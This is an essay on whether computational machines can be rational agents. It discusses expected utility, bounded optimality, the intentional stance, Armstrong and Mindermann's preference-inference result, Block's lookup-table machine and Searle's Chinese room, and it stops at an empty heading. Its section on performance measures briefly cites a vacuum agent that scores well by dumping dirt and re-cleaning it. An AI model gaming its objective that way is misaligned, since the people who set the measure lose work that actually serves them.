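# Rationality in Machines: Computation, Rational Agency and the Capacity to Act Irrationally

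## What do "rational", "irrational" and "agent" mean when said of a machine?

To be rational is to think and act for good reasons. Philosophers since Aristotle have called human beings rational, economists apply the word to buyers and firms, and computer scientists have used it since the middle of the twentieth century to define what they are trying to build. It is still disputed whether a machine that decides by computation alone can be rational or can only behave as a rational being would, partly because the terms have no settled meaning. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, surveyed the concept in AI, economics, philosophy and psychology, and found no agreed definition of a rational agent even within AI.

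The running example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose battery runs low when it is halfway across a living room. It stops cleaning and heads for its docking station. Someone watching says that this was the rational thing to do.

The remark could mean only that docking was the best move open to the robot. It could also mean that the low battery was the robot's reason for docking, as hunger is a person's reason for going to the kitchen. Or it could be praise for the engineers' design. Two people could agree about every detail of the robot's hardware and code and still disagree about whether it had a reason for docking.

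### Kind and praise

In the old saying that human beings are rational animals, "rational" means that they are the kind of thing to which standards of reason apply. The saying is about what people are able to do, so examples of people acting foolishly don't refute it. When someone calls a particular belief, decision or action rational, they are praising it for meeting those standards.

The word "rational" has two opposites, "irrational" and "arational". A gambler who bets on red because black has come up five times in a row is irrational, since standards of reason apply to him and he fails to meet them. A stone that rolls downhill is arational because those standards don't apply to it.

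Now suppose that the robot, with its battery at 5 per cent, drives away from the dock and stops under the sofa. Is that irrational, or is the robot just broken? We don't call a washing machine irrational when it floods the kitchen. If the robot is like the washing machine, then "irrational" is the wrong word for what it did, and "rational" is an equally loose word for successful docking. The docking could still be rational in a borrowed sense, as a supermarket's layout can be rational because somebody planned it well.

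Philosophers apply the standards separately to beliefs (theoretical or epistemic rationality) and to actions (practical rationality). AI researchers similarly distinguish reasoning from behaviour and, as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi observe, they mostly assess behaviour because it is easier to see. In the robot, a stored number for the remaining charge functions roughly as a belief. If a faulty gauge sets that number at 12 per cent when the battery is nearly full, docking is reasonable given the number, even though the number is wrong.

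Philosophers also disagree about what the standards of rationality require. On one account, they are coherence norms, which forbid believing both a claim and its denial, or intending an end while refusing the only means to it. On the rival account, rationality consists in responding to reasons, such as the evidence for a belief or the good that an act would do. The difference matters when attitudes are consistent with one another but wrong about the world. If the robot's battery gauge sticks at 80 per cent, its record of the stored charge, its estimate of running time and its plan to clean two more rooms all agree, and none of them changes as the motors slow down. The robot therefore satisfies the coherence norms. Whether it responds to reasons depends on whether any signal from the slowing motors reached the program. The robot failed to respond to its evidence if a signal arrived and changed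 nothing, but it had no evidence to respond to if no signal arrived.

### What a computation is

A computation is a process that turns inputs into outputs by definite steps. Each step depends only on a rule and on the current state of the machine, and no step calls for insight. (Some programs also draw random numbers, in which case the rule fixes the odds of the next step.)

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of what became the standard AI textbook, use the square-root key of a pocket calculator as an illustration. To find the root of a number x, the program starts with the guess 1. It then replaces its guess z with

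z − (z² − x) / (2z)

and repeats this until z² is close enough to x. For x = 2 the guesses run 1, 1.5, 1.4167, 1.4142. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can carry out the procedure without knowing what a square root is. The robot's control program is a longer affair of the same sort: read the battery, compare the reading with a threshold, fetch the position of the dock, set the wheel speeds.

The same illustration separates what a machine does from how it does it. A calculator could look up roots in a long table instead of computing them, and a user at the keyboard could not tell the difference. Computer scientists call the complete pairing of inputs with actions the *agent function*, and the code that produces it the *agent program*. Roli's *Intelligent agents* borrows a toy version of the vacuum cleaner from the textbook, which operates in a world of two squares. Its program needs only a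 few lines: suck if the square is dirty, go right if the left square is clean, and go left if the right square is clean. For richer tasks, a table becomes impractically large. Russell and Norvig estimate that the one for chess would have about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. This is a strong practical reason to build machines that work out their actions, but in principle very different machinery can still produce the same behaviour.

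### The textbook definition of a rational agent

Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors, such as wheels or a display. This definition is so broad that calling the vacuum cleaner an agent tells us very little about it. They count even a clock as a degenerate agent, since it moves its hands without perceiving anything. They intend the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

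Philosophers often mean much more by "agent". Kibble's *Communication Breakdown* compares the textbook definition with the view of Donald Davidson, who held that an intentional action is one that beliefs and desires explain and rationalise. Davidson also held that a creature can have one belief only if it has many others and the concepts to connect them, and that only a language user can show evidence of this. By his standard, neither the vacuum cleaner nor a cat is an agent.

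The computer scientist's *rational* agent is an agent that does well by a *performance measure*, a rule for scoring what happens. What counts as rational at a given moment depends on that measure, on what the agent has perceived so far, on its built-in knowledge and on the actions available to it. Given these, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected score. In symbols, the expected utility of an action a is

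EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

where P is the probability of an outcome if the agent does a, U is the value of that outcome on the performance measure, and the sum runs over all the possible outcomes.

Suppose the robot can either dock now and finish the room after charging, or clean on and hope to finish before the battery dies. Invented numbers will do:

| | Room finished on time | Room finished late | Robot stranded |
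|---|---|---|---|
| Value on the performance measure | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Probability if it docks now | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Probability if it cleans on | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |

Docking has an expected utility of 0.98 × 80 + 0.02 × 10 = 78.6. Continuing to clean has an expected utility of 0.60 × 100 + 0.40 × 10 = 64. Docking is therefore the rational action unless the chance of finishing in one go rises above about 76 per cent.

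Whether a choice is rational depends on its expected outcome, not its actual one. If a child has unplugged the dock, the robot fails to recharge, but its choice to go there was still rational given the information it had. Russell and Norvig give the example of a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. His decision to cross was still rational. But an agent can also be irrational because it failed to gather information. A pedestrian who steps in front of a lorry because he never looked has acted irrationally, since looking was an available action with a high expected value. The same applies to a robot that could easily take a second battery reading but doesn't.

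The idea is much older than computers. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces it from Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not ends, through the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld, who added probabilities, to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In the 1940s, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions, one can describe the agent as maximising expected utility. One condition is transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C.

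This theorem justifies a description of the agent's choices, but it does not show whether anything inside the agent multiplies probabilities by values. Economists who write that a consumer behaves "as if" she maximised utility accept that she may make no such calculation. The vacuum cleaner could run the whole calculation in the table above, or it could contain a single line of code that sends it home at 20 per cent. If both designs pick the same actions, the two robots are equally rational under the textbook definition.

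### Limits on calculation

Hardly any real chooser could follow the rule as it stands. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) points out that it requires a definite value for every possible outcome, a complete ranking of those values, and a probability for each outcome of each option. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in situations of any complexity. In the middle of a chess game, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves. When Simon tried a method that looks only for clearly won positions, he had to examine fewer than a hundred of these continuations.

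Simon's alternative starts from an *aspiration level*. Suppose a man selling his house decides that $15,000 is acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, he must answer each before he sees the next, and he takes the first that is at least $15,000. Simon later called this satisficing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the term "bounded rationality" to a book he published in 1957, and the term now covers a wide range of such proposals. A satisficing vacuum cleaner would take the first route it found that got it home with some charge to spare, without searching for the shortest one.

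Whether a satisficer is rational or merely has a good excuse depends on whether an agent's limits affect how it ought to reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* distinguishes theorists who dismiss these limits as irrelevant from those who make room for them. The principle that "ought" implies "can" favours making room. So does a case from the statistician Leonard Savage, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which someone must bet on a remote digit of π. The classical theory requires him to act in accordance with everything that follows from what he knows, so he must work out the digit even if doing so would cost him more than the prize. The theory therefore seems incomplete as a standard of good decision-making.

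For machines the most exact repair comes from Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They begin with the trouble in the usual engineering ideal, which they call calculative rationality: a system that will eventually return the right answer. A chess program of this sort finds the best move and may take 10⁵⁰ times too long over it. Russell and Subramanian propose to stop grading acts and to grade programs. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if it runs the program

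l* = argmax V(l, M, E)

where the maximum is over all the programs l that the machine M is able to run, and V is the expected score of that program, on that machine, across the range of environments E in which it will work. In plain words, it is the best program for the machine one actually has.

Russell and Subramanian's main illustration is a mail sorter that must route each letter before the next one arrives. They prove that if the deadline is known, the best program runs the best single decision rule that finishes in time. For example, the sorter might have three rules, with figures borrowed from a separate numerical example of theirs. One takes 2 seconds and yields decisions worth 0.2 on average, another takes 5 seconds and yields 0.5, and the slowest takes 7 seconds and yields 0.7. With 6 seconds per letter, the best program runs the 5-second rule. If the processor were twice as fast,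 the slowest rule would finish in 3.5 seconds and become the best choice. The optimal rule therefore depends on the machine, even when the letters and the value of sorting them stay the same.

A single poor act is weak evidence that a machine is irrational. Even a bounded-optimal mail sorter will put some letters in the wrong bin. A vacuum cleaner that always docks at 20 per cent charge will sometimes leave a room unfinished when it could have finished it, but its program has no fault if every other program that its processor could run would do worse over the machine's lifetime.

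### Whose standard?

Every version of the definition needs a performance measure. Russell and Norvig want an objective one "imposed by some authority", meaning whoever evaluates the agent from outside. The evaluator might score a vacuum cleaner by the dirt it collects in an eight-hour shift, or deduct points for noise and electricity use. Russell and Norvig warn that a clever agent could score very well on the first of these measures by carrying dirt in every morning and cleaning it up again. That agent is rational by the definition, and the person who chose the measure is to blame.

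If guests will arrive within the hour, the value in the table for a room finished late drops from 80 to 20. The expected utility of docking then drops to 19.8, while that of continuing to clean stays at 64. Turning towards the dock, which was the right choice before, is now a mistake, even though the robot and its battery have not changed.

Russell and Subramanian likewise describe the utility function as external to the agent; it sets the problem the designer has to solve. Russell calls this arrangement, in which people define the objectives and the machine does the rest, the standard model of AI. The course notes *FAIKR Intelligent Agents* say the measure is, at least initially, in the mind of the designer or the user, because machines have no preferences of their own.

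An engineer could reply by writing the measure into the program, and some designs do include one, but that may not make it the robot's own. Kibble reports that Davidson thought it did not in the case of military drones, which attack a target because the people who design and operate them want it attacked. The essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* similarly concludes that an imaginary robot built to attack enemies in blue uniforms merely executes behaviour, and that the goal belonged to the agency that programmed it.

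That verdict may be right, but the origin of the goal is not enough to justify it. Evolution gave people hunger, and parents and teachers gave them many of their other aims, yet nobody concludes that a hungry man's wish for dinner belongs to someone else. If the robot's goal is not its own, there must be some further difference between the robot and the man. The textbook has a notion of autonomy, but it concerns information rather than goals. A clock that used its own sensors to adjust to Australian time would be more autonomous than one whose maker foresaw its owner's trip and built in the time change, because the built-in change reflects the maker's intelligence. Similarly, a vacuum cleaner that learns the floor plan is more autonomous than one programmed with it, but learning the plan does not affect whether its aims are its own.

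The textbook definition can therefore establish that docking was the best move by a given measure, but not whether the robot is the kind of thing that has reasons. Philosophers have proposed several tests for that. Under the pattern test, the robot is rational if its behaviour is consistent enough for people to predict it by treating it as a chooser with beliefs and desires, a strategy the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance. Under the capacity test, the robot must be able to think logically, whether or not it does so on the evening in question, and a good record is not enough. Under the possible-error test, the robot is rational only if it could also violate the standards of reason, either through some defect or on purpose, as people occasionally do when irrational behaviour benefits them.

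## Is a system rational if its behaviour follows a consistent pattern?

The best reason to accept the pattern test is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which replaces the loose idea of consistency with four exact conditions on an agent's preferences among lotteries. A lottery is any list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as the vacuum cleaner's 0.60 chance of finishing the room on time and 0.40 chance of getting stranded. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with only one outcome.

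- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: the condition already described, which forbids preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then there is some gamble between A and C that it finds exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a lottery with some chance of A to one with the same chance of B, provided that the two lotteries are otherwise alike.

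An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Its preferences determine the utilities except for the zero point and the size of the unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

An observer can work out the robot's utilities from its choices, without seeing its code. The observer assigns 1 to "finished on time" and 0 to "stranded", then offers the robot a choice between finishing late for certain and a gamble between those two outcomes. The observer raises the chance of finishing on time until the robot switches to the gamble. A robot that acts on the values in the earlier table (100, 80 and 10) will switch at a chance of 7/9, because 7/9 × 100 + 2/9 × 10 = 80. Its utility for finishing late is therefore about 0.78.

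### The money pump

Behaviour that meets the four conditions might be orderly without being rational. The usual argument that rationality requires transitivity is the money pump.

Suppose that the robot prefers cleaning the hall to cleaning the bedroom, the kitchen to the hall, and the bedroom to the kitchen, and that it will use 1 per cent of its battery to move to a room it prefers. It starts in the bedroom with 60 per cent charge, then drives to the hall (59), the kitchen (58) and back to the bedroom (57). It has lost charge without cleaning any floor, but it still prefers the hall to the bedroom, so it keeps circling until the battery is flat after twenty laps. In the traditional version, the agent is a person who pays a trader a small sum for each swap.

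The argument is strong because it judges the robot only by the robot's own preferences. The robot preferred each move, and it also prefers more charge to less, yet the moves together leave it worse off. However, an agent that foresaw the whole cycle could refuse the first swap, and this pump works only against agents whose preferences are cyclic. The other conditions need separate arguments.

Independence is the most disputed of them, largely because of a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would take $1 million for certain over a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them would also take a 10 per cent chance of $5 million over an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. But the second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options, so making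 both choices violates independence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, report that the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found people divided over the rational answer, and that some changed their minds when they heard an argument for one side. So violating independence is much less clearly a mistake than driving in circles until the battery dies.

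### Predicting the robot without opening it

Dennett's intentional stance is closer to what people do when they watch a robot vacuum cleaner than measuring its preferences among lotteries, which hardly anyone does. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) sets out the steps of the stance for a robot whose battery light has just come on. The observer decides to treat the robot as a rational agent. She then works out what it ought to believe, given its position and sensors, which is that the battery is low and the dock is in the kitchen. Next she works out what it ought to want, which is to recharge. Finally, she predicts that it will do whatever best serves that desire if those beliefs are true, so she expects it to head for the kitchen.

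To explain the robot's behaviour, the observer works backwards. The robot has already turned right, and she looks for beliefs and desires that would make turning right sensible. She does not have to hold that the robot really has beliefs, either to explain its behaviour or to predict it. For Dennett, beliefs and desires are tools of prediction, much as a centre of gravity is a tool for predicting when a chair will tip over.

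The stance is less exact than the theorem. Dennett declined to define rationality ("What then do I say rationality is? I don't say"), insisting only that it is neither logical consistency nor believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. Datteri points out that two observers with different ideas of the rational move will therefore predict different moves. Even in chess, where the aim is clear, Dennett estimated that the stance usually rules out only about 90 per cent of the legal moves.

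The psychologist John Anderson's *rational analysis* (1991) does not attribute beliefs or desires to the system it studies. An analyst first specifies the system's goal, which the system can have without desiring anything, as a thermostat does. She then builds a formal model of its environment, using only features that the system can detect, and makes minimal assumptions about its limits, such as a finite memory. From these she derives the best possible behaviour and compares it with what the system does, revising the model if they differ. For the vacuum cleaner, the goal might be a clean floor, the environment a set of rooms in which dirt collects at known rates, and the main limit a battery that lasts fifty minutes. If the robot's docking times match the best schedule, it is rational in Anderson's sense, whatever goes on inside it.

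People also judge one another's rationality by behaviour. They credit a colleague with good judgment without examining his brain, so it looks like prejudice to insist on examining a machine's internal workings before calling it rational.

### A score of 1 for whatever happens

One objection is that the pattern test is too easy to pass. Take any system, and let its utility function be

R(s, a) = 1 if a is what the system does in state s, and 0 otherwise.

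The system maximises this score at every moment, as do the robot that stops under the sofa with 5 per cent charge and a stone that rolls downhill. Even the robot on its circular tour escapes criticism if the observer treats "the kitchen, coming from the hall" and "the kitchen, coming from the bedroom" as different outcomes, because its preferences then no longer form a circle. The test cannot separate rational systems from arational ones if every system passes it. Anderson saw this problem, so he had the analyst use outside constraints to pick the goal.

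In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern in data as real, and not merely read in by an observer, if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit list. His example is six frames of 900 dots each, printed by a program that alternates ten black dots with ten white ones and then adds random noise. Listing a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. A frame with little noise can be described much more briefly as "ten black, ten white, and so on, with the following exceptions". For the noisiest frame, the list of exceptions is so long that this description saves nothing.

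The trivial description of a system's behaviour lists each action separately. Nobody can write that list without already knowing what the system does in every state, so it predicts nothing. By contrast, "It is trying to finish the room without running flat" is one line long and covers a year of the machine's evening runs.

Dennett uses the Game of Life to show how much calculation we can save by treating a system as a rational agent. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off in steps. A cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three on comes on, and any other cell goes off. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. To predict what it does next, someone who knew only the rule would have to calculate the states of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, while someone who treated it as a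 chess player could look for White's best move.

This criterion allows several patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones, who bets on a simple pattern and accepts many errors, and Brown, who bets on a complicated one and makes few. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no need to say that one of them has the true pattern. Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, considers this notion of a pattern too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purposes. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter criterion, under which a system properly instantiates a pattern only if a short program can compute the interpretation that links the two. A stone does not play chess by that criterion, because a scheme matching its tremors to chess moves would have to list the moves one at a time.

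A short description of a system's behaviour is not enough to show that the system has a goal, because the shortest description is sometimes a mechanical rule. Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat closes its switch because it wants the room at 65 degrees and perceives that the room is colder. Jonathan Bennett objects in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways, prompted by different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all of those cases and no others. Saying that the animal wants food identifies something the cases have in common that a chemical explanation would miss. One mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so saying that it wants something adds nothing.

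Bennett's point suggests testing a system by changing its circumstances. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes an imaginary robot whose program fires a laser at anything that registers as blue. In ordinary surroundings, an observer would take its goal to be ridding the world of blue things. But in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot repeatedly shoots the hologram and ignores the projector. With a lens on its camera that swaps blue and yellow, it shoots yellow things and does nothing about the lens. An observer could predict all of this behaviour from the mechanical rule but none of it from the supposed goal.

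A good goal description still fits a system's behaviour when circumstances change. In a passage quoted in *The intentional stance*, a Lancaster University course page, Dennett says that the patterns we describe in terms of belief and desire persist by "absorbing physical perturbations". A robot that goes round a chair, takes the long way when someone shuts the hall door and finds its dock after its owner has moved it gives much stronger evidence of having a goal than one that follows a fixed track home. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, defines a system as an agent to the extent that it adapts robustly, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. A chess program adapts well but only within chess, while a language model can handle a wide range of tasks but may change its behaviour because of an incidental feature of its prompt.

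### Rational, or wrong about everything

Simplicity and robustness do not overcome the result that Armstrong and Mindermann prove. They were working on the practical problem of how a machine that serves people can infer what they want from what they do, when people often act against their own interests.

They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores actions in each state, and the planner turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every state. The planner contains all of the agent's good sense, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy, π = p(R), and has to infer p and R from it.

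Any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line: let the planner ignore the reward and output π. But the pattern test has more to fear from a pair that reverses both signs. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p does with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

With the expected utilities from the earlier example, this comes to:

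| | Dock now | Clean on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward R, planner takes the highest score | 78.6 | 64 | Dock |
| Reward −R, planner takes the lowest score | −78.6 | −64 | Dock |

Either the robot is rational and tries to avoid getting stranded, or it most wants to be stranded and always makes the worst available choice for that goal. No further observation can decide between these descriptions, because they predict the same choice in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer has perfect knowledge of the policy and the environment.

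Scientists often settle such ties by choosing the simpler hypothesis. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. Reversing two signs takes very little code, so the rational and anti-rational pairs are about equally simple. The trivial score, combined with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward, is close to the simplest pair possible. Dennett's criterion is therefore useful against the trivial score only while some behaviour remains to be predicted, because once the observer has the whole policy, adding "it scores 1 for doing that" makes the description only a few characters longer.

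The account that a sensible human judge would give is probably longer, because it has to record how strong each bias is and when it operates, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support the claim that this account is longer with examples, but call it a conjecture. The results about simplicity also assume a programming language in which basic operations like reversing a sign are short. If these results hold, a machine that guessed at human wishes using only simplicity and fit with the evidence could do great damage. For any policy it adopted, some reward function that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half of the worst possible.

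A defender of the intentional stance can reply that the observer never has to consider the anti-rational robot, because the observer starts by treating the system as rational. This is a fair description of how people proceed. People largely agree about what others want and where others go wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about likely goals and roughly sensible behaviour that they did not learn from observation alone. But if the observer assumes from the start that the robot is rational, successful predictions do not prove that it is.

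The difference between pursuing a goal competently and pursuing its opposite incompetently matters more in some systems than in others. An engineer can write a robot vacuum cleaner's docking routine to maximise a score or to minimise a penalty, and nobody would think that the change of sign had given the machine a different goal. In a person, however, pursuing happiness competently is very different from pursuing misery incompetently. If a machine can have goals in the way that a person does, there must be a similar difference in the machine, and we cannot detect it from behaviour without assuming something about what the machine is likely to want.

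### Block's machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the best-known example of sensible behaviour without thought. Block argues against the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason, not being clever.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines programmers who list every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour and keep those that read as conversations in which at least one party always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence in that string. When the judge replies, the machine searches for strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on for an hour. The machine will talk sensibly about anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence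 of a toaster", since any wit in its replies, such as a good pun, came from the programmers.

Block extends the argument from conversation, the easiest case, to vision. He argues that an intelligent creature could have eyes that deliver a limited number of distinct pictures, so it could see only a finite number of sequences of pictures in a lifetime. Programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence and put the list in a robot.

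The machine passes the pattern test easily. Its replies are coherent, they can be described very briefly as "it answers as Aunt Bertha would", and a judge who adopts the intentional stance will predict them as well as he would predict Aunt Bertha's own. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and whose brilliant chess is no evidence that he is brilliant himself.

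An obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation uses about a hundred sentences, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his opponents are offering an account of what intelligence is, and that a counterexample only has to be possible to refute such an account. If they add that an intelligent system must avoid this combinatorial explosion, they have put a condition on its inner workings, and his thesis is that a condition of that kind is needed. Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

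Block's argument defeats a definition based on behaviour, but behaviour can still be evidence of how a machine works. A table for the toy vacuum cleaner with two squares needs only four entries, so we cannot tell from the robot's good behaviour in that world how it produces it. A household robot that copes with thousands of unfamiliar rooms must be working out its actions, because a complete list of them would be too large to store. The more varied the circumstances in which a machine of limited size behaves well, the stronger the evidence that it does not rely on a lookup table as Block's machine does.

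### A consistent fallacy

Datteri separates two things that the intentional stance combines: attributing a mind to a system and attributing rationality to it. Anderson's method attributes rationality without a mind, but an observer can also attribute a mind without rationality. She may suppose that the robot has beliefs and desires and always does the least sensible thing given them. Or she may connect its beliefs and desires to its movements by a regularity, such as "if it desires to recharge and believes that the dock is in room X, it turns towards room X". She will then often predict the same movements as an observer who assumes that the robot is rational, without using the idea of rationality.

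Such a regularity can be a fallacy. Datteri's example is a system that forms the belief that a whenever it believes both b and "if a then b". Logicians call this affirming the consequent. Suppose the vacuum cleaner works this way and has stored that charging fails if the dock is unplugged. One evening charging fails because of dust on the contacts. The robot concludes that the dock is unplugged and sends its owner a message about the plug. It does this every time charging fails, so anyone who knows the rule can predict the message.

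Datteri is writing about what observers may assume, but an engineer could easily build this robot, and it would satisfy every coherence norm discussed so far. Its preferences can meet all four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, because those conditions govern choices among lotteries and don't cover how an agent arrives at its probabilities. Its beliefs are also consistent, because it could be true at once that the dock is unplugged, that charging has failed, and that charging fails when the dock is unplugged. The robot's mistake is in how it gets from the evidence to its conclusion.

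An observer can always defend the claim that the robot is rational by attributing another belief to it. Datteri notes that if the robot turned away from the kitchen when its battery was low, the observer could suppose it believed there was a more powerful dock in the dining room. But each added belief makes the description longer, and by Dennett's criterion there is hardly a pattern if the observer must keep adding beliefs to explain what the robot does.

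A better defence of the robot is that its rule suits its environment. If nine out of ten charging failures in this house happen because someone has pulled out the plug, the rule is right nine times out of ten, and it may be the best shortcut available to a small processor. The rule would count as rational under rational analysis, which judges behaviour by how well it fits the environment. In a workshop where dust causes nine out of ten failures, the same robot would be ignoring its evidence if it kept blaming the plug after its owner had repeatedly reported that the plug was in. Its behaviour would be just as consistent as it was in the house, so an observer would have to compare the robot's beliefs with the evidence it received to find the fault.

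### What consistency establishes

If a system's choices follow a consistent pattern, it will not defeat its own preferences as the circling robot does, and an observer can predict it from a short description. If the observer has also said what counts as success, she can praise its choices as rational in the textbook's sense. But none of this shows that the system is a rational kind of thing, since a fixed rule, a long enough table or a habitual fallacy can also produce a consistent pattern.

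Robustness is better evidence of rationality than a consistent pattern is. A robot's owner can test for it by moving the dock, shutting the hall door or putting dust on the contacts, then seeing whether the robot still gets its battery charged and whether it stops reporting an unplugged dock when the dock is plugged in. A robot with a small memory that managed all of this in ways its makers had not foreseen would have to compute what to do, step by step, from what it detects. The case for calling it the kind of thing that can be rational or irrational would then depend on whether such steps can amount to reasoning.

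## Can a computation amount to reasoning?

A student remembers that his exam is tomorrow and that he hasn't opened the textbook. These two beliefs make him so anxious that he starts to believe he is ill. They cause the new belief, but he doesn't infer it from them, as he might infer that he is going to fail. So one piece of information in a system can lead to another without any reasoning, and philosophers disagree about what else reasoning requires.

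To test their proposals, suppose that the robot vacuum cleaner stores sentences in code. D stands for "the hall door is shut", U for "the dock is out of reach", and D → U for "if the hall door is shut, the dock is out of reach". The program's only instruction for using these sentences is to add the string Y whenever the memory holds the strings X and X → Y. The scanner detects the shut door, and the program stores D. The memory already holds D → U, so the program adds U, and the robot sends its owner a message about the door. Logicians call the step from D and D → U to U *modus ponens*, and it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. But did the robot conclude that the dock was out of reach, or did the program only add a string to its memory?

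### The Chinese room

The instruction matches strings by their shape. It would still add U if D meant that the moon was full, or meant nothing. The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that no such process is enough for understanding.

Searle's target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. A reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although the story never mentions this. Schank's program could give similar answers, and some researchers claimed that it literally understood the stories.

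Searle imagines that he is locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but he has sheets of Chinese writing and a rule book in English that tells him which characters to pass out in response to those that come in. He recognises the characters only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and the characters he passes out are answers. In time, his answers look as good to someone outside as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and those answers look equally good, but he understands only the English stories.

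The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* presents Searle's argument in two premises. If the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese. Searle could run it without understanding Chinese. So no program is enough to understand Chinese. Unlike Block's example of a machine with a list of replies, the argument applies to every program, however it arrives at its answers.

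If Searle is right, U means something only to the owner or engineer who reads it. Smithies raises a similar doubt about a machine described by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, which changes one symbol into another only when the matching argument is valid. It seems possible to build such a machine without building a rational thinker.

The most common answer to Searle is the *systems reply*, according to which the man in the room is only a part, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rule book, scratch paper and stored characters understands Chinese. Searle responds that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for a hamburger. If someone says that a separate subsystem in his head understands Chinese, Searle answers that this subsystem knows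 only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

This response assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. The philosopher Jack Copeland, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rejects this assumption because modules in our brains solve the equations that let us catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them ourselves. David Cole asks what would happen if someone outside wrote in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe the man or draw on his memories. If anyone understands those questions, it isn't him, so his ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence that nobody does. This weakens the argument considerably, but it gives no positive reason to think there is any understanding in the room.

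A positive reason would have to explain where the meaning comes from. One suggestion is that a program needs a body with sensors, which the vacuum cleaner has. Searle's man could object that scanner readings would reach him as more meaningless shapes, but this objection again concerns what the man knows. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two conditions that many theories of representation share. An internal state must reliably carry information about some feature of the world, and the system must use that information to guide what it does. Most such theories add that the state must have the function of carrying this information, a function it can get from evolution, training or a designer's intentions. D appears when the hall door is shut, changes the robot's route, and is there for that purpose. By this standard, D represents the shut door, whether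 or not a man running the program by hand would understand it.

Even a system that receives only symbols can develop states of this kind. Millière and Buckner discuss a neural network trained only on written lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers found that they could read the board position from the network's internal activity. When they altered the part of that activity that recorded a single square, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Othello is a small, closed world, and it is much less clear whether language models represent the real world in the same way.

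Searle holds that machines can think, because brains are machines and they think. He attributes their thinking to their causal powers, which he says a program alone does not supply. His argument therefore implies that computation alone cannot, even in principle, be sufficient for reasoning, but it leaves open whether an artificial machine with some other feature could reason.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

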